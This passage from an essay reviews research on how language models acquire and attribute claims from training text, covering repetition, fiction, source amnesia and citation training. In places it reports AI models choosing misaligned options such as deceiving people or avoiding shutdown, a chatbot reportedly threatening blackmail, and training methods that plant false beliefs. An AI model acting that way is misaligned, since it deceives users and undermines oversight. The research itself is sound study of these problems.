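Goldman's reasoning about dependent opinions implies that a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, while a second user who reached the same conclusion independently adds some. The models did almost the opposite, giving a lot of weight to a repeated table even when no new user supplied it and only a little to a second user when the table wasn't repeated.

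Schuster and colleagues cite research on a similar effect in people, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate to someone who has encountered it before, sometimes even when its source has little credibility. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Training one small model further and using a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72% of the model's original preference between sources.

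These tests asked for an immediate choice, with no reasoning beforehand. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) included models that reason before they answer. When a model had only an untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and was told to ignore such sources, every model still repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. Yet the same models could correctly say which sources were better. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and reasoning models did best, apparently because they could write down a judgement of each source and then use it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may be out of date.

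### Reasons, monitoring or neither

Reductionists require reasons for trusting testimony that don't rest on other testimony. A model's preference for newspaper style doesn't meet this requirement, because the model learned it from agreement among texts. The statements marked with Krasheninnikov's reliable tag matched the answers in the training data, but those answers were also text.

A less strict theory might allow reasons that come from text, but the model would still have to believe the claim because of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model as it answered questions about an alias, to detect which tag had introduced the alias. The probes failed with the standard word order, so the model was probably not answering on the grounds that a reliable source had supplied the definition. The source's record had affected how much the model learned, but the model seemed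 to have no access to that record afterwards. Someone who accepts the date 1703 because the author has been right before can reconsider if she discovers that his record was invented, but the model would have no comparable way to connect that discovery with the date.

A model may also give reasons that played no part in its learning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false claims in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. Before further training, when the model's answers agreed with a claim, they nearly always cited the prompt as the source. The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false claims, each document preceded by the claim it supported. Afterwards, its answers often presented new claims from the prompt as the model's own knowledge. In one example, the answer cited a made-up authority for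 the false claim and called the true account outdated. A citation in a chatbot's answer therefore does not by itself show that the model learned the claim from that source.

Goldberg's unconscious monitoring describes some of these findings better. Implausible claims took more documents to learn and remained brittle, which looks like the result of a check against earlier beliefs. But more documents still strengthened them, so the check slowed learning more than it prevented it. The check also depends on whether the model responds to what is true or only to what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance on these claims rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving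 steadily.

There is much less evidence that models monitor who makes a claim. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. The notices weakened uptake of the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked whether it could trust the documents, a model easily recognized that they were false. Training on chats that told the model to *pretend* a claim was true did prevent uptake.

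A notice like this is about as clear a defeater as a document can contain, and a careful person who read it would suspend judgement. The model could understand the warning, but training on the document still changed its answers. In this respect the model is closer to Quinn, who believes Kevin whatever the evidence against him. Preferences for tags and styles show that training can respond to signs of unreliability, but the response is too weak and too easily reversed to count as the monitoring that Goldberg requires.

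A model that reasons about documents in its prompt can come closer to having reasons for relying on a source. It may identify one document as fan fiction and another as an encyclopedia, and answer from the encyclopedia because of that difference. A local reductionist would still object that the model learned from text how reliable encyclopedias are, though Lackey's hybrid view could be more favourable. A model that answers 1703 directly from its weights makes no such comparison.

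## Fiction, irony and other text that asserts nothing

A hotel that gives the wrong founding date for Saint Petersburg on its web page is still making a claim about the city. Much of the text in a training corpus is not offered as fact. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, a former student named Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker in Saint Petersburg. Dostoevsky did not claim that the murder happened, so a reader who believed it did would not be taking his word for it.

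No theory of testimony would justify a reader of *Crime and Punishment* in believing that Raskolnikov's murder really happened. Anti-reductionists would not defend the belief, because Dostoevsky did not present the murder as true. Reductionists could not appeal to his reliability, because a reliable witness can still invent every event in a novel. Pretraining still adjusts a model's weights to make each sentence of the novel more probable, as it does with an encyclopedia, so the model has to learn from the novel without learning that Raskolnikov existed.

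### The fiction operator

In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis suggested that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is usually short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street". The short sentence is not true, because there was no Holmes, but the long one is. "In the stories" is an operator, a phrase that attaches to a whole sentence and changes what would make it true. If F(p) stands for "in the fiction, p", then one of these inferences is valid and the other is not:

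- **Valid**: F(p) and F(if p then q), therefore F(q)
- **Invalid**: F(p) and (if p then q), therefore F(q)

Lewis noted that the only building at 221B Baker Street was a bank. It doesn't follow that Holmes lived in a bank, either in the stories or in fact.

*About the Unreal* (2025) makes the same point about "Superman is strong", which we can assess only relative to a fictional context that the speaker leaves unstated. Fiction can also describe real people, as in alternative histories where Nelson loses to Napoleon at Trafalgar, so a learner can't separate fiction from fact just by remembering which names are invented. The learner has to keep the operator attached to the statement.

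A novel's sentences almost never include the operator "in this story". The words "a novel" may appear on the title page and nowhere in the next 500 pages, so the learner has to supply the operator. A learner that fails to do so will store a fictional murder in Saint Petersburg as fact, alongside the city's founding in 1703. The training loss does not directly penalize this mistake, because the words the learner is trained to predict also omit the operator.

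### Cues that a sentence is not a claim

Several other kinds of text contain sentences that their writers do not put forward as true. Each has its own cues.

| Kind of text | Example | Usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | "Peter laid the first stone in 1712, and the pike winked at him." | Title page, invented characters, reports of private thoughts |
| Irony | "Sure, Peter put the whole city up in a weekend." | Exaggeration, conflict with well-known facts |
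| Joke | "Why did Peter build on a swamp? The rent was low." | Stock openings, a punchline |
| Role-play | "I, Peter, founded my city in 1712." | An earlier instruction to play a part, speakers' names |
| Hypothetical | "Suppose Peter had founded the city in 1712." | "Suppose", "if" and "would" |
| Quoted falsehood | "The hotel's website says that Peter founded the city in 1712." | Quotation marks, "says" or "claims", a correction |

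Many of these writers do assert something, but a careless reader would mistake what it is. The ironist implies that the city took a long time to build. The person who quotes the hotel correctly asserts that its website gives this date.

The cues that a sentence is not meant as an assertion also differ in how easily a model can use them. A hypothetical normally carries its cue in the same sentence. Irony may have no cue in the wording, so a reader needs background knowledge to recognize it, such as roughly how long it takes to build a city. A writer who quotes a false date may correct it only in the next sentence. The correction then comes too late to affect a model's prediction of the date, though the model can also learn from the correction.

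The clearest sign that a novel is fiction may be its title page, which can be far from the passage a model is processing. For most of the pretraining that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Pretraining*, the model could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, or perhaps 1,500 words. A 100,000-word novel fills more than 60 such stretches, and only one includes the title page. In the others, the model would have to recognize fiction from the writing itself.

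### Working out who is writing

A network that estimates what kind of source it is dealing with, as in the earlier example of the reference work and the forum, can revise the estimate as a passage goes on. Suppose that a passage about Peter the Great is, before the model has processed any of it, four times as likely to come from a history as from a novel. It then describes what Peter was thinking as he fell asleep, which we can suppose is 50 times as common in novels. By Bayes' theorem,

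P(novel | text) / P(history | text) = P(novel) / P(history) × P(text | novel) / P(text | history)

The odds in favour of a novel are now 0.25 × 50, or 12.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. A network need not do this calculation explicitly, but one that behaves as if it did will assign a higher probability to a talking pike.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models do something like this. Andreas wrote a program that generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. No article named its author. A small network trained on these articles still produced new ones whose statements fitted a single author. A probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy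 from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one kind of author, 89% of its output matched that author's beliefs.

He also describes a 2017 experiment with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and changing the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

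These results support the general mechanism, but all of Andreas's invented authors mean what they say. To handle fiction, a network must also learn that some authors write sentences they don't believe. Andreas acknowledges that real corpora include text written with no particular intention to communicate. He also argues that a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has only the beliefs of whichever author it is currently imitating. He sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given claim, which makes it harder to treat the model as a believer.

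### Truthful authors and popular misconceptions

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggested how a model that imitates authors could still learn to favour the truth. Truthful authors tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model might group these authors into a "truthful persona" and use it to answer questions on subjects where it has seen little text from any one of them.

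They tested this on small networks trained on arithmetic. Each equation carried the name of an invented author, and each operation had a true meaning and a false one. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. When a new author had been truthful about three operations, the network predicted true answers from that author on a fourth. In another version, each established author was right about only half the operations, and there was little overlap in which operations different authors got right. The network then tended to predict false answers from the most truthful new author. Truthfulness generalized only when the truthful authors in the training data formed a recognizable group.

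Probes also showed that the network had computed both the true and the false answer, whichever author it was imitating. Keeping fiction separate from fact would require something similar. The model would need to have both the real founding date and a novelist's date available, and the context would determine which one it gives.

For evidence from a real language model, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. The questions invite popular errors, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. The best model Lin and colleagues tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write. Later work found that truthfulness rose again in still larger models.

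Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automatic judge, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut them to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. The model seems to have switched personas, since the training taught it none of the facts it needed. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model could have learned that instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found that truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

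The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score today may mean that the answers were in the model's training text. Results on misconceptions were unsteady in the 2026 pretraining study described earlier, which suggests that models still do not reliably distinguish true claims from merely popular ones.

Imitated misconceptions and misread fiction need different remedies. People who repeat the claim about blood type usually believe it, so their posts are testimony, and a model that learns the claim from them has learned it from sincere but mistaken witnesses. A model that treats Raskolnikov as a real person has mistaken a story for testimony. TruthfulQA includes questions about myths and fairy tales as well as science and law, so it mixes the two problems. A model could keep the fiction operator perfectly and still fail the question about blood type.

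### Whether models keep stories apart from the world

Scoring a test of this ability takes care. Quahog is a town in Rhode Island in the cartoon *Family Guy*. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) counts statements about such fictional places as neither true nor false. It separates them from statements about newly invented things because the fictional places have probably appeared in training corpora. On Lewis's account, "Quahog is in Rhode Island" is true with the operator "in *Family Guy*" and not true without it, so a model that answers "yes" may not be mistaken.

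A better test is to ask the model whether something is real. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Qwen3-14B, an open chatbot model, gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3%. So an ordinary model can recognize famous fiction as fiction, at least when asked directly.

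The separation was fragile. Nutter and colleagues trained the model on synthetic documents about AI systems with particular habits, such as promoting themselves or showing concern for animals. The documents presented invented companies and products as real but were not about Harry Potter. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance. Nutter and colleagues call this "reality drift".

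They suspect that the new training damaged what the model had learned in post-training. To test this, they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. The resulting model believed in the documents' inventions as firmly as before, but the figure for Harry Potter was only 25%. If they are right, post-training helps a model keep fiction separate from fact.

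The drift may also be shallower than the model's answers suggest. When Nutter and colleagues used probes to compare real things with ones they had made up for the test, the gap in Qwen3-14B shrank from 30 points to about 10, mainly because the real things scored as less real. The scores for the made-up things hardly changed. A model can become more likely to answer "real" about a made-up thing without representing it the way it represents Princess Diana.

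A visible mark on the training text helps a model keep real and fictional things apart. Sutradhar and Roger used the same kind of test on versions of Qwen3-8B, with 24 real things and sets of 24 fictional ones. Models trained to believe a single false claim lost much of the distinction between real and fictional. The model trained on many false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it supported, kept most of it. In Nutter and colleagues' study, putting a short tag before each document cut the average probability assigned to famous fictional things being real from 52% to 26%. Neither mark labelled the text as fiction. Perhaps the models tied the unusual content to the marks, so less of it spread to other subjects.

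Marks do less to stop a model from believing the documents' own claims. Slocum and colleagues, who found that notices of falsehood barely weakened belief in plausible claims, also tried announcing that each document was a fake from "Makebelievistan". This made a difference only for the most absurd claims. The instruction to pretend had worked in chats, but at the top of a document it only weakened belief. They suggest that training on the chats, where the model itself was pretending, changes a part of the network used for role-play without affecting the model's ordinary answers.

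This would be a working version of the fiction operator, but it is a conjecture about where the changes go, and few novels in a corpus come with an instruction to pretend. Without one, a model may have only the style to identify a novel as fiction. Li and colleagues found a modest preference for newspapers over novels, which shows that style has some influence, but an operator would have to do more than reduce a story's influence on what the model believes.

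### What people learn from novels

People also drop the qualifier "in the story" from claims they read in fiction. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories that included correct and incorrect remarks about the real world. A character might call the Atlantic the largest ocean, for example. On a later test of general knowledge, readers were more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, if a story had supplied it. They often thought they had known the answers before reading the story.

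In follow-up experiments published in 2006, Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning readers about errors did little good, but asking them to look for errors in each sentence as they read did help. Slocum's results are strikingly similar, in that a general warning achieved less than a task that changed how the model handled the text. But the human readers knew that the plot and characters were invented, and their mistakes were about background details, which novelists usually get right.

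That habit is reasonable. The philosopher Stacie Friend argues in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* (2017) that readers assume whatever is true in the real world is also true in a story unless the story rules it out. Readers assume, for example, that Raskolnikov has two lungs without being told. Writers rely on this assumption, and it encourages them to get the setting right. Raskolnikov's lodgings are near the Haymarket, a real square in Saint Petersburg, and a reader can learn about the square from the novel. A learner that kept the operator on every sentence would never believe a false detail from a story, but it would also fail to learn true ones, such as the fact that Saint Petersburg has a square called the Haymarket.

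The best policy is therefore to drop the "in the fiction" operator from some claims and keep it on others, which takes knowledge of the genre. Realistic novels are fairly trustworthy about streets and much less so about what famous people said in private. A reader who has compared novels with maps and found that they usually agree has some reason to trust the next novel's description of a street. A model could learn a similar pattern from novels and reference works that mention the same places.

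Fiction may teach a model more about language than about places. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on a mixture that included novels, each with two billion words of text. The first made better predictions overall on Wikipedia articles that neither had seen, but the version trained partly on novels did better on words such as "you" and "could". The paper credits fiction with improving that version's grasp of how writers keep track of people in a text, which a model can learn without believing what the novels say.

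### Stories about AI

A chatbot may act like a character from a novel or film about AI without ever having taken that character to be real. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. On this account, it answers that Paris is the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say so, and the corpus contains many examples of people stating such facts where accuracy matters. The corpus also contains novels and screenplays in which an AI attacks people to protect itself, and a conversation that resembles such a story can lead the chatbot to play that part. In this context, the paper discusses reports from February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail.

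On this account, the chatbot doesn't have to believe that any AI ever rebelled. "In the film, the computer refuses to be switched off" can keep its operator and still supply the next line. (Whether *everything* a chatbot says is make-believe is a separate question, about its statements to users.)

Tice and colleagues tested whether writing about AI in the training corpus affects a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave each one scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option before post-training.

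| Training text | Scenarios matched by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% is impressive because the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. It also carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so neither 45% nor 51% shows much of a preference. The increase also disappeared on the other scenarios.

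After post-training, the version with good examples still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on the ordinary corpus. But the version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

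The experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed technical discussion of AI as well as text about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The added documents included science fiction and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. To find out whether a model treats stories about AI differently from reports, researchers would have to compare the effects of training it on the same events told as news and as a novel. If both versions changed its behaviour equally, the fiction operator would have made no difference for this purpose.

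## Knowledge kept after its source is lost

A model that answers 1703 from its weights alone has no record of where it got the date. Many people similarly remember the date but have forgotten where they learned it. Philosophers disagree about whether such people are still justified in believing it, and the same question arises for nearly everything a model can state without looking it up.

### How training loses the source

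In its simplest form, training changes the weights by a small step for each batch of text. After T batches, the weights are

θ_T = θ_0 − η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

Here θ_0 stands for the starting weights, η sets the size of the steps, and g_t is the slope of the loss on batch t. The final weights depend on the sum of the steps, and nobody can recover the separate steps from that sum, just as a bank balance of £500 doesn't show who paid in. An encyclopedia article about Saint Petersburg adjusts the same weights as a hotel's web page or a recipe for soup. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) note in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single parameter encodes a fact, and that recall depends on activity spread across the network.

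The training objective doesn't require a model to link a claim to its origin. The page text it learns to predict often leaves out the web address, the author's name and the publication date. If a page says "according to the city archive", the model can learn to associate the claim with the archive. If the text doesn't give a source or date, storing one doesn't lower the loss.

Even a complete record of training might not reveal where a model learned that Saint Petersburg dates from 1703. One natural measure of a page's effect is the difference it makes to the answer:

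effect of page d = P(1703 | whole corpus) − P(1703 | corpus without d)

If thousands of pages give the same date, removing any one of them from the training text hardly changes the model's answer, even though together they explain it. Asking which page taught the model a fact makes more sense when only a few pages mention it.

### Source amnesia in people and models

Source amnesia is remembering information but forgetting where it came from. Daniel Schacter and colleagues studied it in 1984 in patients with amnesia, who could repeat newly learned facts but not recall their source. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, apply the term to language models. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to give a citation. The model cited and summarized a paper that does not exist.

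Amnesia is an imperfect comparison because it implies that the model once had the source. Someone who reads a date in a guidebook sees the cover and may remember the book for a week. A model often learns from a page's text without ever processing the page's address.

People can also work out where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson and colleagues, who developed the theory of source monitoring, proposed that people judge this partly from the qualities of the memory. Memories of things people perceived tend to contain more sensory detail, and memories of things they imagined tend to contain more traces of their own thinking (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*). A reader who remembers a photograph of the fortress beside the date may correctly conclude that she saw the date in the guidebook. Pretraining leaves a model with no comparable memory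 of reading a page. If the model names a source for 1703, it may only be inferring which books usually contain such dates.

Ranjan and colleagues tested whether six open models could keep track of sources within a conversation. The models went through a series of word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked afterwards who had supplied each word, and given no feedback, the models correctly identified about 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. They often credited the user with words they had produced themselves, and people make similar mistakes. The models made these errors even though the conversation, which recorded who had supplied each word, was still available to them. Models usually have no such record for text from pretraining.

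### Sally and the broccoli

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks us to imagine Sally, who read last year in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has found no other evidence. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024) traces the debate that followed about what justifies Sally's belief now that she has forgotten her evidence. If nothing does, many of our beliefs are unjustified, because we forget the evidence for most of what we know.

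Goldman answers that Sally's past still counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this a historical theory of justification. Goldman's version is a form of reliabilism, on which a belief that was justified when it entered memory stays justified if a reliable process preserves it. Time-slice theories deny that the past matters directly, so whatever justifies Sally's belief today must be true of her today.

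Many time-slice theorists are internalists, who hold that justification depends on the believer's mind. Some add that the believer must have access to what justifies her. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee suggest two things that might justify Sally's belief now. Her recollection may be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence. She has also probably picked up new evidence, since it is common knowledge that broccoli is healthy.

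Goldman replies with a second case, in which Sally read the claim in the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and again forgot the source. She now feels just as confident as the first Sally. If that feeling justifies one of them, it seems to justify both, yet Goldman finds it obvious that the tabloid reader does not know that broccoli is healthy. Michael Huemer similarly objects that if someone adopts a belief through wishful thinking, it would be odd if forgetting how she came by it made the belief justified.

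Some philosophers accept this result. They argue that the tabloid reader has lost her reason for doubt and can reasonably trust a belief whose origin she has forgotten if she knows she is usually careful about what she believes. Sakuragi tries to distinguish the two Sallys without appealing to the past. On his account, people keep a belief through many related dispositions, and someone who loses every ground for a belief usually loses the belief too, so a belief that began with good evidence probably still has some support. David Barnett (2022), in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, argues that the usual motives for internalism also allow past mental states to count, which would reduce the disagreement between the two sides.

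Suppose a model gives the founding years of two towns, each with a probability of 0.95. It learned the first from pages written by the town's archivists and the second from pages that an advertiser made up. Goldman's theory treats these answers differently even if nothing in the model distinguishes them. A time-slice theorist has to find the difference in the model's current state. That probability is the nearest equivalent to Sally's confidence, and it has the same weakness, because enough repetition of a false claim can produce it.

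Feldman and Conee's second suggestion is more promising. A model that gives 1703 as the founding date of Saint Petersburg may also be able to state that the city celebrated its 300th anniversary in 2003, which supports the date. This also resembles the network of dispositions that Sakuragi describes. But related facts, like agreeing pages, are better evidence if they came from independent writers, and the weights do not record whether they did.

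Historical theories suit models in one respect, since they don't require access to the lost evidence, but they do require that the belief was justified to begin with. If a base model was never entitled to accept the claims in its documents, even a reliable memory has no justification to preserve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a puzzle about memory in which a demon creates Vic, an exact mental duplicate of a man named Ric. Some of Ric's stored beliefs are justified, and some of Vic's seem to be too, but Vic has no past to justify them. Developers create such a duplicate whenever they copy a model's weights to another computer. Someone who thinks a belief's justification depends on its history could reply that copying preserves justification in the same way as memory. The relevant history would then belong to the weights, whichever machine they run on.

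### Burge on memory as preservation

Tyler Burge, whose Acceptance Principle defends default trust in testimony, also has a theory of memory that might explain how the first Sally keeps her entitlement. He points out that "any reasoning in time must rely on memory". By the fortieth step of a proof, a mathematician is no longer thinking about her grounds for the third. On Burge's view, memory preserves the support those grounds gave without adding any of its own. He thinks testimony works similarly, carrying a claim from another person as memory carries one from an earlier self. Sally would then still be entitled to her belief about broccoli, even though she can't say what supported it.

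A model's weights could be one more link in this chain. An archivist establishes the date, her article adds it to the training corpus, and the weights carry it to the model's answer. If each link preserves both the claim and its support, the answer is still supported even if the model has retained nothing about the archivist.

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, compare two people who discover that they were hallucinating. The first used a diagram to understand a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Learning that the diagram was never there does not undermine her justification, because she understands the proof. The second, Ben, believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him. If he learns that he hallucinated her telling him, he loses his justification. Christensen and Kornblith are criticizing Burge's claim that testimony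 can justify beliefs independently of perception, but their example also explains why a lost source matters more for some claims than for others. A model can recheck a proof without knowing who wrote it, but its support for the date of a city's founding depends on someone having reported that date.

Another difficulty is that memory may not preserve beliefs at all. Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, agrees that people can reason from what they remember without first proving that their memory is reliable. But he argues that memory keeps only a trace, from which the mind reconstructs the belief. This seems closer to what a language model does, since it computes each answer instead of retrieving a stored sentence.

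A reliabilist can accept construction as long as it usually gives the right result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that constructive memory in people does not generally sacrifice truth. It matters more to Burge that the content recalled is the content originally taken in. A model probably meets this condition when it answers 1703. When asked about an obscure village, it may construct a plausible year that no page ever gave. The two answers can look the same to the user, but no writer's support could have been preserved in the second.

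### When a source turns out to be bad

If a hotel chain admits that it invented the local histories on its website, including founding dates for 300 towns, a historian who keeps footnotes can find every claim that depends on the website and check it again. Sally can't do this with her belief about broccoli, because she has forgotten that she read it in the *Enquirer*. If she hears that the *Enquirer* made up its health stories, she may still believe that one.

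A model is likely to be in Sally's position. Further training on news of the hotel's confession could teach it that the website was unreliable, but its weights may not link the website to the 300 dates. The confession is a defeater for those dates, but the model can't apply it to them. Its developers could delete the pages and train a new model, at great expense. Since they have the pages, they could also test the existing model on each of the 300 dates. If it repeats a false date, they can correct the model, but they may not know whether the hotel caused the error.

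Researchers have tried several ways of reconnecting a model's claims to their sources. A method might provide a citation, a cause or a reason. A citation names a document that supports the claim, and a cause is a document that led the model to make it. A source gives the model a reason only if the model's acceptance of the claim depends on how it regards that source, so that it would reconsider the claim if the source proved unreliable.

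### Training a model to cite its sources

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and taught a model to produce it. They used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 100,000 synthetic documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, and its identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The model first learned to predict the documents with their identifiers. It then practised answering questions and citing identifiers for half of the documents, and the researchers tested it on the other half.

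Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of each document worked poorly. When it was at the end, the model learned to produce it after a whole document, but a question gives the model only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for those answers its first citation was right 47.3% of the time, or 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers. The repetition increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An identifier at the end could also work if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. The training documents also had to appear several times with their sentences in different orders.

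In this experiment, each fact appeared in only one document, so a correct citation also identified where the model had learned the fact. A model trained on web text might learn a date from a forum and cite an encyclopedia that happens to give the same date.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic documents and identified them by title. The baseline, *passive indexing*, put the title at the end of each passage. In *active indexing*, a language model also wrote new training examples from the documents. Some asked about the contents of a named document, and others answered a question from several documents and cited each one. The table shows the percentage of correct citations by Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

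| Documents | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Newly invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Active indexing helped most where the title was hard to guess. A Wikipedia article's title is usually the name of its subject, so a model can often cite the right article without having learned to connect the fact to its source. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked for Khalifa and colleagues, gave only 2.5% on both scientific papers and invented documents. Active indexing required much more training, since the new examples contained about seven times as much text as the original documents.

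Simple repetition fails because a model can memorize which title belongs to a text without being able to identify the source of a particular fact. In a further test on the invented documents, a passively indexed model that had made many passes through them gave the right title 74.6% of the time when shown the whole document, but only 6.0% of the time after answering a question about it. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

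A correct citation does not establish that the model learned the claim from the cited document. For Wikipedia and web pages, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the claim elsewhere. They also allowed the model to cite only titles in the collection, so it could choose the wrong document but not invent one. Without such limits, chatbots used to invent references often. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which 86% to 91% of the references that chatbots produced from memory were fabricated.

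A correct citation is valuable because the user can open the document and judge it for herself, but it doesn't show that the model has a reason for its answer. In both methods the model states the answer before the source, so the answer may not depend on the source. Researchers could test whether it does by telling a model that one of its documents was a hoax, without saying what was in it, and then asking about facts that appear only in that document. If the model withdrew those claims, it would be using its sources much as the historian uses her footnotes.

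### Adding web addresses to training text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method called MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. Most web corpora already contain this information. The loss excluded the address, so the model used it to predict the text without learning to produce it. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

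A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Each result comes from a single training run. Placing a web address before a question could also change the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

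One might conclude that the model had learned which sites to trust. But when Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. What helped was knowing which documents belonged together, and the model did not need to recognize the names. It might still learn from the documents themselves that one group is more useful than another, as Krasheninnikov's model did with random tags. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not establish it. (A real address can also reveal where a page comes from, which a random string hides.)

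The method could make a model's use of a claim depend more on the claim's source, which is part of what having a reason requires. That dependence would also have to hold when a user asks a question with no address attached. The method does not provide citations, because the model is never trained to name an address.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that source labels can make this harder. They trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 related artificial grammars. Half of the training strings began with up to five labels showing which grammar had produced them, and the other half had no labels. The models then had to complete new, unlabelled strings. The table shows how often the completed strings were grammatical.

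| Labels in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When models saw enough of the string, labels did little harm and sometimes helped. When they saw only five symbols, models that had trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Probes showed that these models were also worse at working out the grammar from a short string, apparently because they had so often been able to rely on the labels instead. A question such as "When was Saint Petersburg founded?" is also short, and gives little indication of whether the answer should resemble an encyclopedia or a novel. Real text is much richer than these strings, so the effect may differ in size, but it is a reason to test models on short questions before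 concluding that addresses help them use their sources.

### Searching the corpus for the answer

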